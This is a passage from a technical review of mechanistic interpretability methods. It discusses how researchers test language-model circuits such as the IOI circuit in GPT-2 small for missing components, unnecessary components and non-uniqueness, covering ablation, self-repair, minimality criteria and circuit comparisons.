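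They tested the procedure on GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges for three tasks: IOI, the task about the years of a war, and a grammatical agreement task. Ablating the combined circuits did more damage than ablating noising circuits of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP, the method that misses OR gates entirely. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than circuits from denoising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 1,000 edges on IOI, two noising circuits from Edge Pruning differed by about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits. This would be expected if noising picks one input of each OR gate arbitrarily, although averaging two masks could also make the circuits more consistent for other reasons.

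In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly received edges from heads with different roles, such as the duplicate token head and previous token head that an induction head needed together. This fits the idea that OR gates contain interchangeable parts. The AND and OR labels are less certain for individual edges. Chen and colleagues checked them by removing one or two edges into the same component, but they had used the same kind of comparison to choose the sizes of the two circuits.

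### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests for omitted information as well as omitted components. The claim must specify what information each part carries, and the tester replaces each part's output with its output on another input that is equivalent under the claim. If a head supposedly carries only the position of a name, the replacement can come from any prompt with the name in the same position. For a part outside the circuit, all inputs are equivalent, so the replacement can come from any of them. If the claim is correct, the model's behaviour should stay intact. A drop in performance means that some part carries information the claim leaves out.

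Wang and colleagues ran a narrower check of this kind on the heads that detect a repeated name. They claimed that these heads pass on the position of the name's first mention rather than the name itself. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from sentences that repeat a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the position signal had at least 88% of that effect.

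Whether scrubbing reveals a redundant path depends on the prompts. Suppose A and B each detect repeated names, the model answers "yes" if either detects one, and the circuit again includes only A. The tester replaces B's output with its output on a random prompt. If half the prompts contain a repeated name, the replacement will wrongly indicate one in half of the prompts without any, so a quarter of all answers will be wrong, which exposes the omission. But if every prompt contains a repeated name, as in IOI, the replacement is always right and the circuit passes. The circuit also passes if the tester switches B off. The prompts should therefore include cases where the behaviour ought not to occur.

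### Components that work against the answer

A search for useful parts easily misses components that lower the task score. In the IOI circuit, the two negative name movers attend to a name and push its logit down. They do this reliably for names in general. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' output, the input name was among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. With both heads removed, the circuit's average logit difference was 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. Putting one back lowered it to 3.13 or 3.27, depending on which one. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, so that its training loss is lower when it is wrong.

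A method that keeps only the components that most improve task performance will never select attention heads that oppose the correct answer. Its circuit may then score higher than the full model. Ranking components by the absolute size of their effect avoids this omission. So does measuring the distance between the circuit's output and the full model's, with KL divergence for example, because removing an opposing head also increases that distance.

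Averages can hide missing components whose effects cancel. If a circuit lacks one head that adds 1 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 1, and the effects are additive, the circuit's average matches the model's. The incompleteness score is also 0 for every set K of circuit heads removed from both, because the two missing heads stay in the model and still cancel. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt is more likely to reveal the missing heads, because two heads rarely cancel exactly on every prompt.

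### Compensation after ablation

Opposing heads also make ablations harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads now raised the correct name's logit. They labelled eight of these "backup name movers". Each had an effect above an arbitrary threshold of 2% and did not belong to another group. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the subject, and one lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The negative name movers had also weakened, and one of them, 10.7, now raised the correct name's logit, so part of the apparent compensation came from reduced opposition.

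A 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that this study covered one dataset of factual statements. They looked at single heads on ordinary training text instead. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. If no later component reacted to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect. Any difference is self-repair:

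self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair in many heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of training text, and they also found it in other model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some damage on average. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, from hardly any to enough to raise the logit above its value before the ablation. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect barely predicted the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

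One cause involves no other head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything that remains grows slightly:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

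Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers). Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced with an average and 100% when it was replaced with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm could account for as much as 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written, and these neurons differ between prompts.

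### Opposition that was already there

The preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from later components that always oppose the ablated one in proportion to its signal, rather than from a response to damage. Removing the signal would also remove this opposition, so the output would recover part of what it lost. A model's weights don't change during an ablation, so later components apply the same function to a different input, unlike the recovery after a brain lesion that the term "self-repair" may suggest. Experiments can settle whether that function switches on below some level of signal or responds steadily throughout.

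A single ablation can't distinguish the two, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps. Their task asks the model whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified a core of one or two neurons that carries a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They set the strength of the core's signal with a number λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at −1 the value from the partner statement, and at 0 the value halfway between. They then measured how much a later direction *r* (a neuron or another fixed direction in the weights) contributed to the verdict at each strength, and fitted a straight line:

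E(λ) = own + γλ

*own* is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly *r* responds to that signal. For one neuron in Mistral 7B, *own* was −0.393 and γ was −0.398. In the normal model, the line gives a contribution of −0.79, so the neuron works against the correct verdict. The contribution is −0.39 with the signal neutralised and almost exactly 0 with it reversed. Someone who compared only the normal and neutralised cases would see a rise of 0.40 and might call it compensation.

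The usual ablations implicitly set λ to different values that nobody chose. Suppose a core neuron outputs 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that 5 is neutral. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it below even its output on the false statement. On the true statement, λ is then −1.67, which more than reverses the signal. On the false one, λ is +1.67, which makes the signal stronger than normal. Mixing such cases could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

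Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, which means that they respond to the core but not necessarily linearly. Of the 68, 52 had negative slopes, the pattern that looks like repair, and the other 16 passed the core's signal on. To check linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the values at ±0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new points, depending on the model.

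These points lie between the fitted ones, so they test whether the response is smooth, not whether it is exactly linear. A curve fitted to the same three points predicted the intermediate points considerably better than the straight lines did. Below λ = −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer fit. The results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, but they support a straight line only as an approximation.

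The main experiments cover only one task and one output token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 may therefore not hold for other components. They also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in three directions. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in an opposite signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

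They also repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the swap could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the next largest. This head is known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict, which convincingly explains why it weakens when the name movers contribute less to the prediction.

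The evidence is weaker for the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues count 11.6 among them, but it is not in the original circuit. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed, two are in the same layer as the core, so the core cannot affect them, four followed the line with fairly small slopes, and two (10.1 and 10.6) did not respond measurably. The four heads that most resemble name movers are 10.1, 10.6, one that the core cannot affect, and one with a very small slope. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the heads that best fit the idea of a backup. It also left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, whereas Wang and colleagues removed all three, so it would not have detected a backup that switches on only when all three are gone.

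Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was the third exception. Its response was curved until Ahmad and colleagues also held head 10.7 fixed. The response then became nearly straight, and its slope almost quadrupled. A head's slope therefore depends partly on what else the experimenter allows to vary.

### Whether a compensating component belongs in the circuit

When LayerNorm causes the recovery, the ablation underestimates the removed head's importance, but there is no missing head to add. The estimate can be corrected, for example by holding LayerNorm's scaling factor at its normal value.

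Whether a circuit should include a true backup, which does nothing until another component fails, depends on what the claim is about. An account of normal operation can leave it out, provided the omission is stated, because the backup plays no part in producing the answer on a normal run. But anyone predicting what happens when the circuit is disabled needs to know about it. The completeness test requires including backups, since a circuit without them will fail the test as soon as K contains the components they replace.

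If Ahmad and colleagues are right about a component, it influences the output on every normal run and belongs in the circuit even on the narrower view. Its role should then be described as "opposes the name movers" rather than "takes over when they are absent". To distinguish these roles, a researcher can measure the component's contribution in the intact model and then at several strengths of the signal, instead of comparing only the normal run with a full ablation.

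Testing only the intact model may not show whether a circuit omits a component. For another neuron in Mistral 7B, *own* was +0.095 and γ was −0.093, so its contribution on a normal run is close to zero. A search for components that matter in the intact model would miss it, and ablating the core would make it look like a backup switching on. The fitted line suggests that the neuron responds to the core even in the intact model, and that on normal inputs this response happens to cancel the rest of its contribution.

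## Testing for components that do not belong

Adding a useless component to a circuit does not lower its faithfulness or completeness scores, and the whole model passes both tests perfectly. A researcher who keeps adding components until a circuit passes therefore needs another test to find the ones that don't belong. Removing each component in turn and checking whether the score changes can identify useless components, but it can also make a useful component look useless when another can do the same job.

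### The minimality test

Take again the model with heads A and B, either of which is enough for a logit difference of 3. The correct circuit lists both, but testing one head at a time would reject both. Wang and colleagues avoid this by first removing another set of heads, K. A component v in the circuit C then gets this score:

minimality(v, K) = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

F is again the average logit difference, and K ∪ {v} means K together with v. The circuit is minimal if every component has a high score for at least one choice of K. Heads A and B are each necessary only when the other is absent. With B already removed (K = {B}), removing A lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so A scores 3. B also scores 3 when K = {A}.

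The minimality test is lenient because K can be chosen freely. A head passes if a single K gives a large change, so a longer search makes the test easier to pass. Each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has about 34 million possible sets K. Searching longer has the opposite effect on the completeness test, which requires a small gap for every K. For most heads, Wang and colleagues removed other heads of the same class, but they chose K more carefully where this gave a poor score. The table shows some of their results.

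| Head v | Heads removed first (K) | Before removing v | After removing v | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate token | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.8, induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 9.6, name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | The other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

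Head 0.1 clearly belongs. Head 9.0 only just reaches the 1% change that Wang and colleagues call nontrivial, and only after most of the heads that write names to the output have been removed. LayerNorm's rescaling alone could produce a change of that size. Removing head 9.6 raised the score, but the head still passes because the formula ignores the direction of the change.

A researcher can limit this leniency by fixing K in advance, for example as the rest of the component's claimed group, and by also reporting the result with K empty. They can also add a few heads from outside the circuit and search for a favourable K for each. If these outside heads reach 1% just as easily, the threshold doesn't separate heads that belong from heads that don't.

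Some later work does not use K. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that fit equations to data, ablates everything outside the circuit, then also ablates the circuit's components one at a time. A component passes if performance falls far enough below that of the intact model. Researchers therefore can't choose a K that makes a doubtful component pass, but the test rejects both members of a redundant pair. Because the drop is measured from the intact model, components also pass more easily when the circuit already performs worse than the model. For example, if the threshold is 0.4 and the circuit is 0.3 below the model, a component that contributes only 0.1 passes.

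### Circuits that pass with parts they don't need

Niels and Iván show that the formal criteria can give absurd results even when K is chosen fairly. In their toy model, node A does the task, and the constants −1 and +1 cancel in the final sum unless one is set to zero. The score F is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
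| A, −1 and +1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Start with the circuit of A and −1. With K empty, its incompleteness score is |0 − 1| = 1, so it fails the completeness test. The obvious remedy would be to add the missing +1, but removing −1 works too. The circuit then contains only A, and there are just two sets K to check:

- K empty: |F(A) − F(full model)| = |1 − 1| = 0
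- K = {A}: |F(nothing) − F(−1 and +1)| = |0 − 0| = 0

Removing a component can make a circuit complete, so a high incompleteness score can mean that the circuit has a harmful extra part, even though the name suggests a missing one.

The full model is faithful and complete by definition. It is also minimal, because removing any one of its three nodes takes F from 1 to 0, which gives each node a minimality score of 1. But the circuit with only A also passes all three tests, so the full model passes them even though two of its three nodes are unnecessary.

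Node −1 passes the test even in the circuit it ruins, because removing it raises F from 0 to 1 and the formula counts this as a large change. Head 9.6 passed because of the same flaw. A better test would check whether removing a component moves the circuit's output towards the full model's or away from it. Counting only falls in the score would not fix the flaw, because the negative name movers lower the score in the normal model and a faithful account should include them.

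The example depends partly on the reference value. If the researcher replaced the −1 node with its average, which is also −1, nothing would change and the node would fail the minimality test, as it should. But this only helps when a node's output is exactly constant. If two nodes' outputs varied from prompt to prompt but always canceled, each would still look indispensable when tested alone, because replacing one with its average leaves the other's variation in the sum.

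### Removing components in groups

Niels and Iván conclude that minimality should apply to every subset of components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a small logical network. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six nodes with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Node v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful only if it gives the same output as the full network for every input.

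| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | No single component is removable | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components is removable | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit has the same problem as the toy model with constants. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone leaves the wrong output, x₂ XOR x₁, but removing both leaves the correct one, x₂. Most automated searches prune one component or edge at a time, so they can stop at a circuit like this one.

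Pruning components one at a time is enough if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, if a circuit stays faithful after a pair of components is removed, it also stays faithful when one of them is put back, so the search could have removed the other by itself. The IOI circuit shows that monotonicity can fail in language models. With a tolerance of 0.2, the naive circuit of 13 heads is faithful, but adding the other 13 heads increases the gap to 0.46 and makes the circuit unfaithful.

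Hadad and colleagues can guarantee monotonicity by requiring faithfulness over continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values that meet certain conditions. They can also calculate a lower limit on circuit size. If removing a certain group of components always destroys faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set with a member from every such group is therefore no larger than the smallest faithful circuit. Some of the circuits they found by pruning matched this limit, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful. However, their experiments used small image classifiers, and the proofs still require too much computation for large models.

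If a circuit is small enough, a researcher can test every subset of its edges. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), a preprint, obtains circuits of this size by changing the model. Each round cuts the edges with the lowest estimated importance, then trains a small set of extra weights to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining edges. Of the 19 resulting circuits that could be tested exhaustively, 11 were exactly minimal and 8 still contained removable edges, even though the search had pruned each circuit until further cuts failed. Testing pairs also revealed dependencies that tests of single edges had missed.

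These results describe the retrained models. For IOI, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of them with previously documented roles. A circuit of similar accuracy in the unmodified model needed 61 heads, 36 of them with no documented role. The training may have moved the functions of those 36 heads elsewhere, so the original model could still depend on them, and they may not be false positives.

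Subset tests also have to account for redundancy. A test that requires only faithfulness will remove B from the circuit of A and B, because A is enough, even though the completeness test requires B. The test should therefore require the smaller circuit to be both faithful and complete. B then has to stay, because a circuit with only A is incomplete. The two constants can still be removed, because in their case the circuit with only A passes.

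### Comparing each edge with a random one

All of these tests need a threshold for what counts as a change. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set one by measuring how much an irrelevant edge matters. They add a random path from the circuit's input to its output, remove one of the added edges, and record how much the score changes on an average prompt. They repeat this 10,000 times for the larger circuits and 1,000 times for the smaller ones. An edge of the original circuit should matter more than most of these random edges.

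The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit edge being tested has a larger effect than removing a random edge more than 90% of the time. Suppose the tested edge wins 8,700 of 10,000 comparisons. If the true rate were 90%, we would expect about 9,000 wins, with a standard deviation of 30. Because 8,700 is far too few, we reject the hypothesis and count the edge as unnecessary. Testing many edges would produce some false alarms, so Shi and colleagues divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges tested. The circuit fails if even one edge is found unnecessary.

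This procedure assumes that each edge belongs unless there is evidence against it, so passing doesn't prove that an edge belongs. It also assumes that the random paths are irrelevant. If the circuit is incomplete, a random path may supply something it lacks. Removing that path then has a real effect, so the edges already in the circuit need larger effects to pass.

Shi and colleagues also test two other ideal properties:

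- **Equivalence:** the null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. A circuit fails if the data contradict this.
- **Independence:** the null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores. A circuit fails if the two are still related, because the rest of the model then still has information about the task.

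They applied the three tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr models, whose true circuits are known, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
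| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |

The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three trained circuits did so on 10% or fewer.

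The docstring result is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. The main text counts the circuit as minimal, but in an appendix Shi and colleagues write that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones. The main text also reports that the random edges had almost no effect in this model, so an edge can have a larger effect than they do and still have little effect. Some of the docstring circuit's edges can in fact be removed without hurting performance.

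Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. They report in their introduction that two circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect, while their detailed results give about 20% for IOI and about 50% for greater-than. This is stronger evidence of over-inclusion than the single-edge test, which makes both edges of a redundant pair look unnecessary even when the circuit needs one of them. If the removed edges had included every route for a necessary signal, faithfulness should have fallen.

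The IOI result is consistent with the earlier finding that all 26 heads matter at least a little, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not. The model may still sometimes use the removed edges, since Shi and colleagues measured only faithfulness here, and removing a backup route can leave faithfulness unchanged.

### Random sets of the same size

Comparing a whole circuit with random ones tests whether its particular components matter or any set of that size would do. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding paths until they reached a chosen number of edges. Their null hypothesis was that the real circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of such circuits. To reject this with 100 random circuits, the real circuit had to beat at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, and the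 docstring and induction circuits beat random ones containing 30%.

They also compared the damage from removing each circuit with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model and could include parts of the circuit being tested, removing the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging.

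However, the size of the damage can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues swapped in values from a paired prompt, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal output for the paired prompt, while replacing only the circuit leaves different parts of the network responding to different prompts.

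Matching the layers matters because a head in an early layer can affect far more later components than a head near the output. Half of the IOI circuit's 26 heads are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. A random draw of 26 from the model's 144 heads would put six or seven there on average, so a difference in damage might reflect depth alone. Matching by layer can be difficult in small models. Layer 10 has 12 heads and six are in the circuit, so every matched set drawn from outside the circuit must include the same six remaining heads.

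A control that tests the whole circuit at once cannot detect individual components that do not belong. A good circuit with five useless heads added will still easily beat random sets. The number of edges doesn't reveal useless components either, although some papers use "minimality" to mean size alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines it as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, and *MechRL* (2026) defines it as the number of edges. A circuit of 400 edges in GPT-2 small contains little more than 1% of the model's edges, but half of those 400 could still be unnecessary.

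### Components that every task needs

A component can pass all these tests without being specific to the behaviour. If ablating it damages every task, it may support the behaviour without being part of its particular mechanism. To test for specificity, a researcher ablates the component and measures the damage on the target task, on several other tasks and on ordinary text. (*MechRL* instead uses "specificity" for the comparison with a random circuit of the same size.) In an invented example, ablating one head removes 60% of the normalised score on IOI and no more than 5% on any other task, while ablating an MLP block removes 70% on IOI and between 65% and 80% on the others. The MLP block has the larger effect on IOI, but a researcher learns more from the head about how the model performs that task in particular.

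The result depends on which comparison tasks are used. An induction head will look specific to IOI if none of the other tasks involve repeated text, and general if they all do. The comparison set should therefore include tasks that share some steps with the target task and tasks that share none.

The first MLP block of GPT-2 small shows why the choice matters. When Wang and colleagues knocked it out, the logit difference changed sign, a far larger effect than most heads in their circuit have. They still left all MLP blocks out of the circuit because they were studying how attention heads move information between tokens. When they tested what the name mover heads copy, they used the vector after the first MLP block as the head's input, in effect treating that block as part of how the model represents a name. They did not measure the damage on other tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment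 whether the block is needed for tasks in general.

The best argument for including a general-purpose component is that the mechanism doesn't work without it. Editing or removing it will change the behaviour, and someone relying on a circuit that omits it would not expect this. Excluding all general-purpose components would also remove some of the best-understood parts of the IOI circuit. On sequences of random tokens repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores in GPT-2 small for attending to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. These heads do general jobs, but an account of IOI without them would not explain how the model detects the repeated name.

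The best argument for excluding general components from a circuit is that a circuit should explain why the model does one task rather than another. If every circuit includes the same large core of general components, each circuit mostly describes what any prediction requires, and unrelated tasks appear to share a mechanism. Severe damage from removing a component is also poor evidence that it has a specific role, since a model that can no longer represent its input will fail at everything.

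Generality alone is therefore a bad reason to exclude a component. A better test is whether the component carries information that decides the answer. A researcher can patch in its value from a prompt that differs only in that information, such as which of the two names occurs twice. If the answer changes accordingly, the component belongs in the circuit, however many other tasks use it. If replacing its value with zeros destroys the behaviour but patching has no effect, the component probably only provides support, and the researcher can list it separately as something the circuit requires. However, a component with a backup may belong in the circuit and still show no effect until the researcher patches the backup too.

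## Different circuits that pass the same tests

The tests for missing and unnecessary parts all start from one claimed circuit, and none of them checks whether a different circuit would also pass. If several circuits would pass, the behaviour has no single correct list of parts, and an edge missing from one circuit may be unnecessary in another.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each possible subgraph with everything else removed and called it perfect if it got every validation example right. They found 85 perfect circuits.

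They then counted the ways to read each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of the two inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we put the cut-off at 1.5. Both readings are consistent with the rest of the network as long as other neurons supply whatever distinction is lost in the reading. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, about 45,500 in total.

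Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each version. They accepted a match only if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

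Explanations of this network can therefore differ in four ways:

- Different circuits reproduce the behaviour.
- The same circuit has different consistent readings.
- Different algorithms match the network's internal states.
- The same algorithm matches at different places in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training networks to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

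These counts use a lenient standard. A perfect circuit had to be accurate but not complete or minimal, so adding a harmless edge to one produced another. However, the search ignored interpretations that spread a gate over several neurons, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They had made those layers only three neurons wide to be able to enumerate the circuits, so this result is weak evidence about language models.

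### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The rule is the same whatever the tokens are. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

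In models with more than 70 million parameters, each circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy on its own band. The results for the smallest model are less informative because the full model got only 30% to 67% of the prompts right.

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two together. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 70, the index is 70/130, or 0.54. Circuits from different bands had an average index of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. For circuits from different samples of the same band, the index was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher. The difference was reliable, so the band influences which edges ACDC selects, but repeating the search on another sample from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands.

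If the model really handled rare words by a separate mechanism, the edges that ACDC selected only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. To test this, the Darmstadt researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those unique to one condition. They then calculated:

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

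In Pythia-410M, such edges raised accuracy by 0.450 on their own condition and by 0.434 on the others, an efficiency of 96%. Efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. OR gates could explain this difference, because ACDC may keep different inputs to the same gate in different runs, so none of those inputs would be common to all five conditions.

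The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The common-word circuits therefore lacked edges that rare words needed, so they would be under-inclusive as an explanation of copying in general, however well they did on common words.

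### Whether the comparison could detect a real difference

Finding no specialised mechanism is informative only if the method would have found one that existed. The Darmstadt researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired only the memorised rule. These ablations showed, before any circuit search, that the two rules used different parts of those six models.

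The procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from different samples of the same rule. Edges unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. This control is useful but fairly easy, because two mechanisms in a large pretrained model could share far more parts than the two tested here, one built mainly from attention heads and the other mainly from MLP blocks.

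The copying experiment could also easily miss small own-band advantages. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy. The advantages it found were about that size, between 0.016 and 0.029, and were statistically significant in all five models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats this remaining advantage as a side effect of resampling, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. Neither result is strong evidence for this. Under zero ablation, the three largest models performed so badly that the added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.004, which left almost no room for an advantage. Under mean ablation, the own-band advantage was about 0.07 in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, larger than under resampling, but it varied too much to be significant. The results rule out a large specialised mechanism,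 but not a small one.

ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the comparison would not show this difference.

The overall result was similar on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Edges unique to one band again transferred well, with 94% to 99% efficiency for the bands with matched word lengths. But rare words did not consistently lead to larger circuits, and the unequal transfer reversed direction in four of the five models. The pattern in Pythia-1.4B may therefore be specific to the copying task.

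### Keeping a component's other edges

Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component, so it can hide differences between circuits that edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, would reveal. Suppose head H can send information to heads A and B. One circuit contains the edge from H to A, and another contains the edge from H to B. A source-level test keeps both edges for both circuits, so it can't tell them apart.

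Source-level evaluation also inflates the scores of incomplete circuits. For the edges common to all five conditions in the copying task, source-level accuracy exceeded edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

A source-level score can show that a set of components is enough when all their connections are intact, but it can't show that the selected connections alone are enough. The Darmstadt researchers therefore recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, with source-level scores as an upper limit.

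### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The obvious way to choose among several plausible circuits is to take the most faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the edges) on the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym tasks, using 30 random seeds for each method. They forced every circuit to be the same size as the published one, so that no circuit had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

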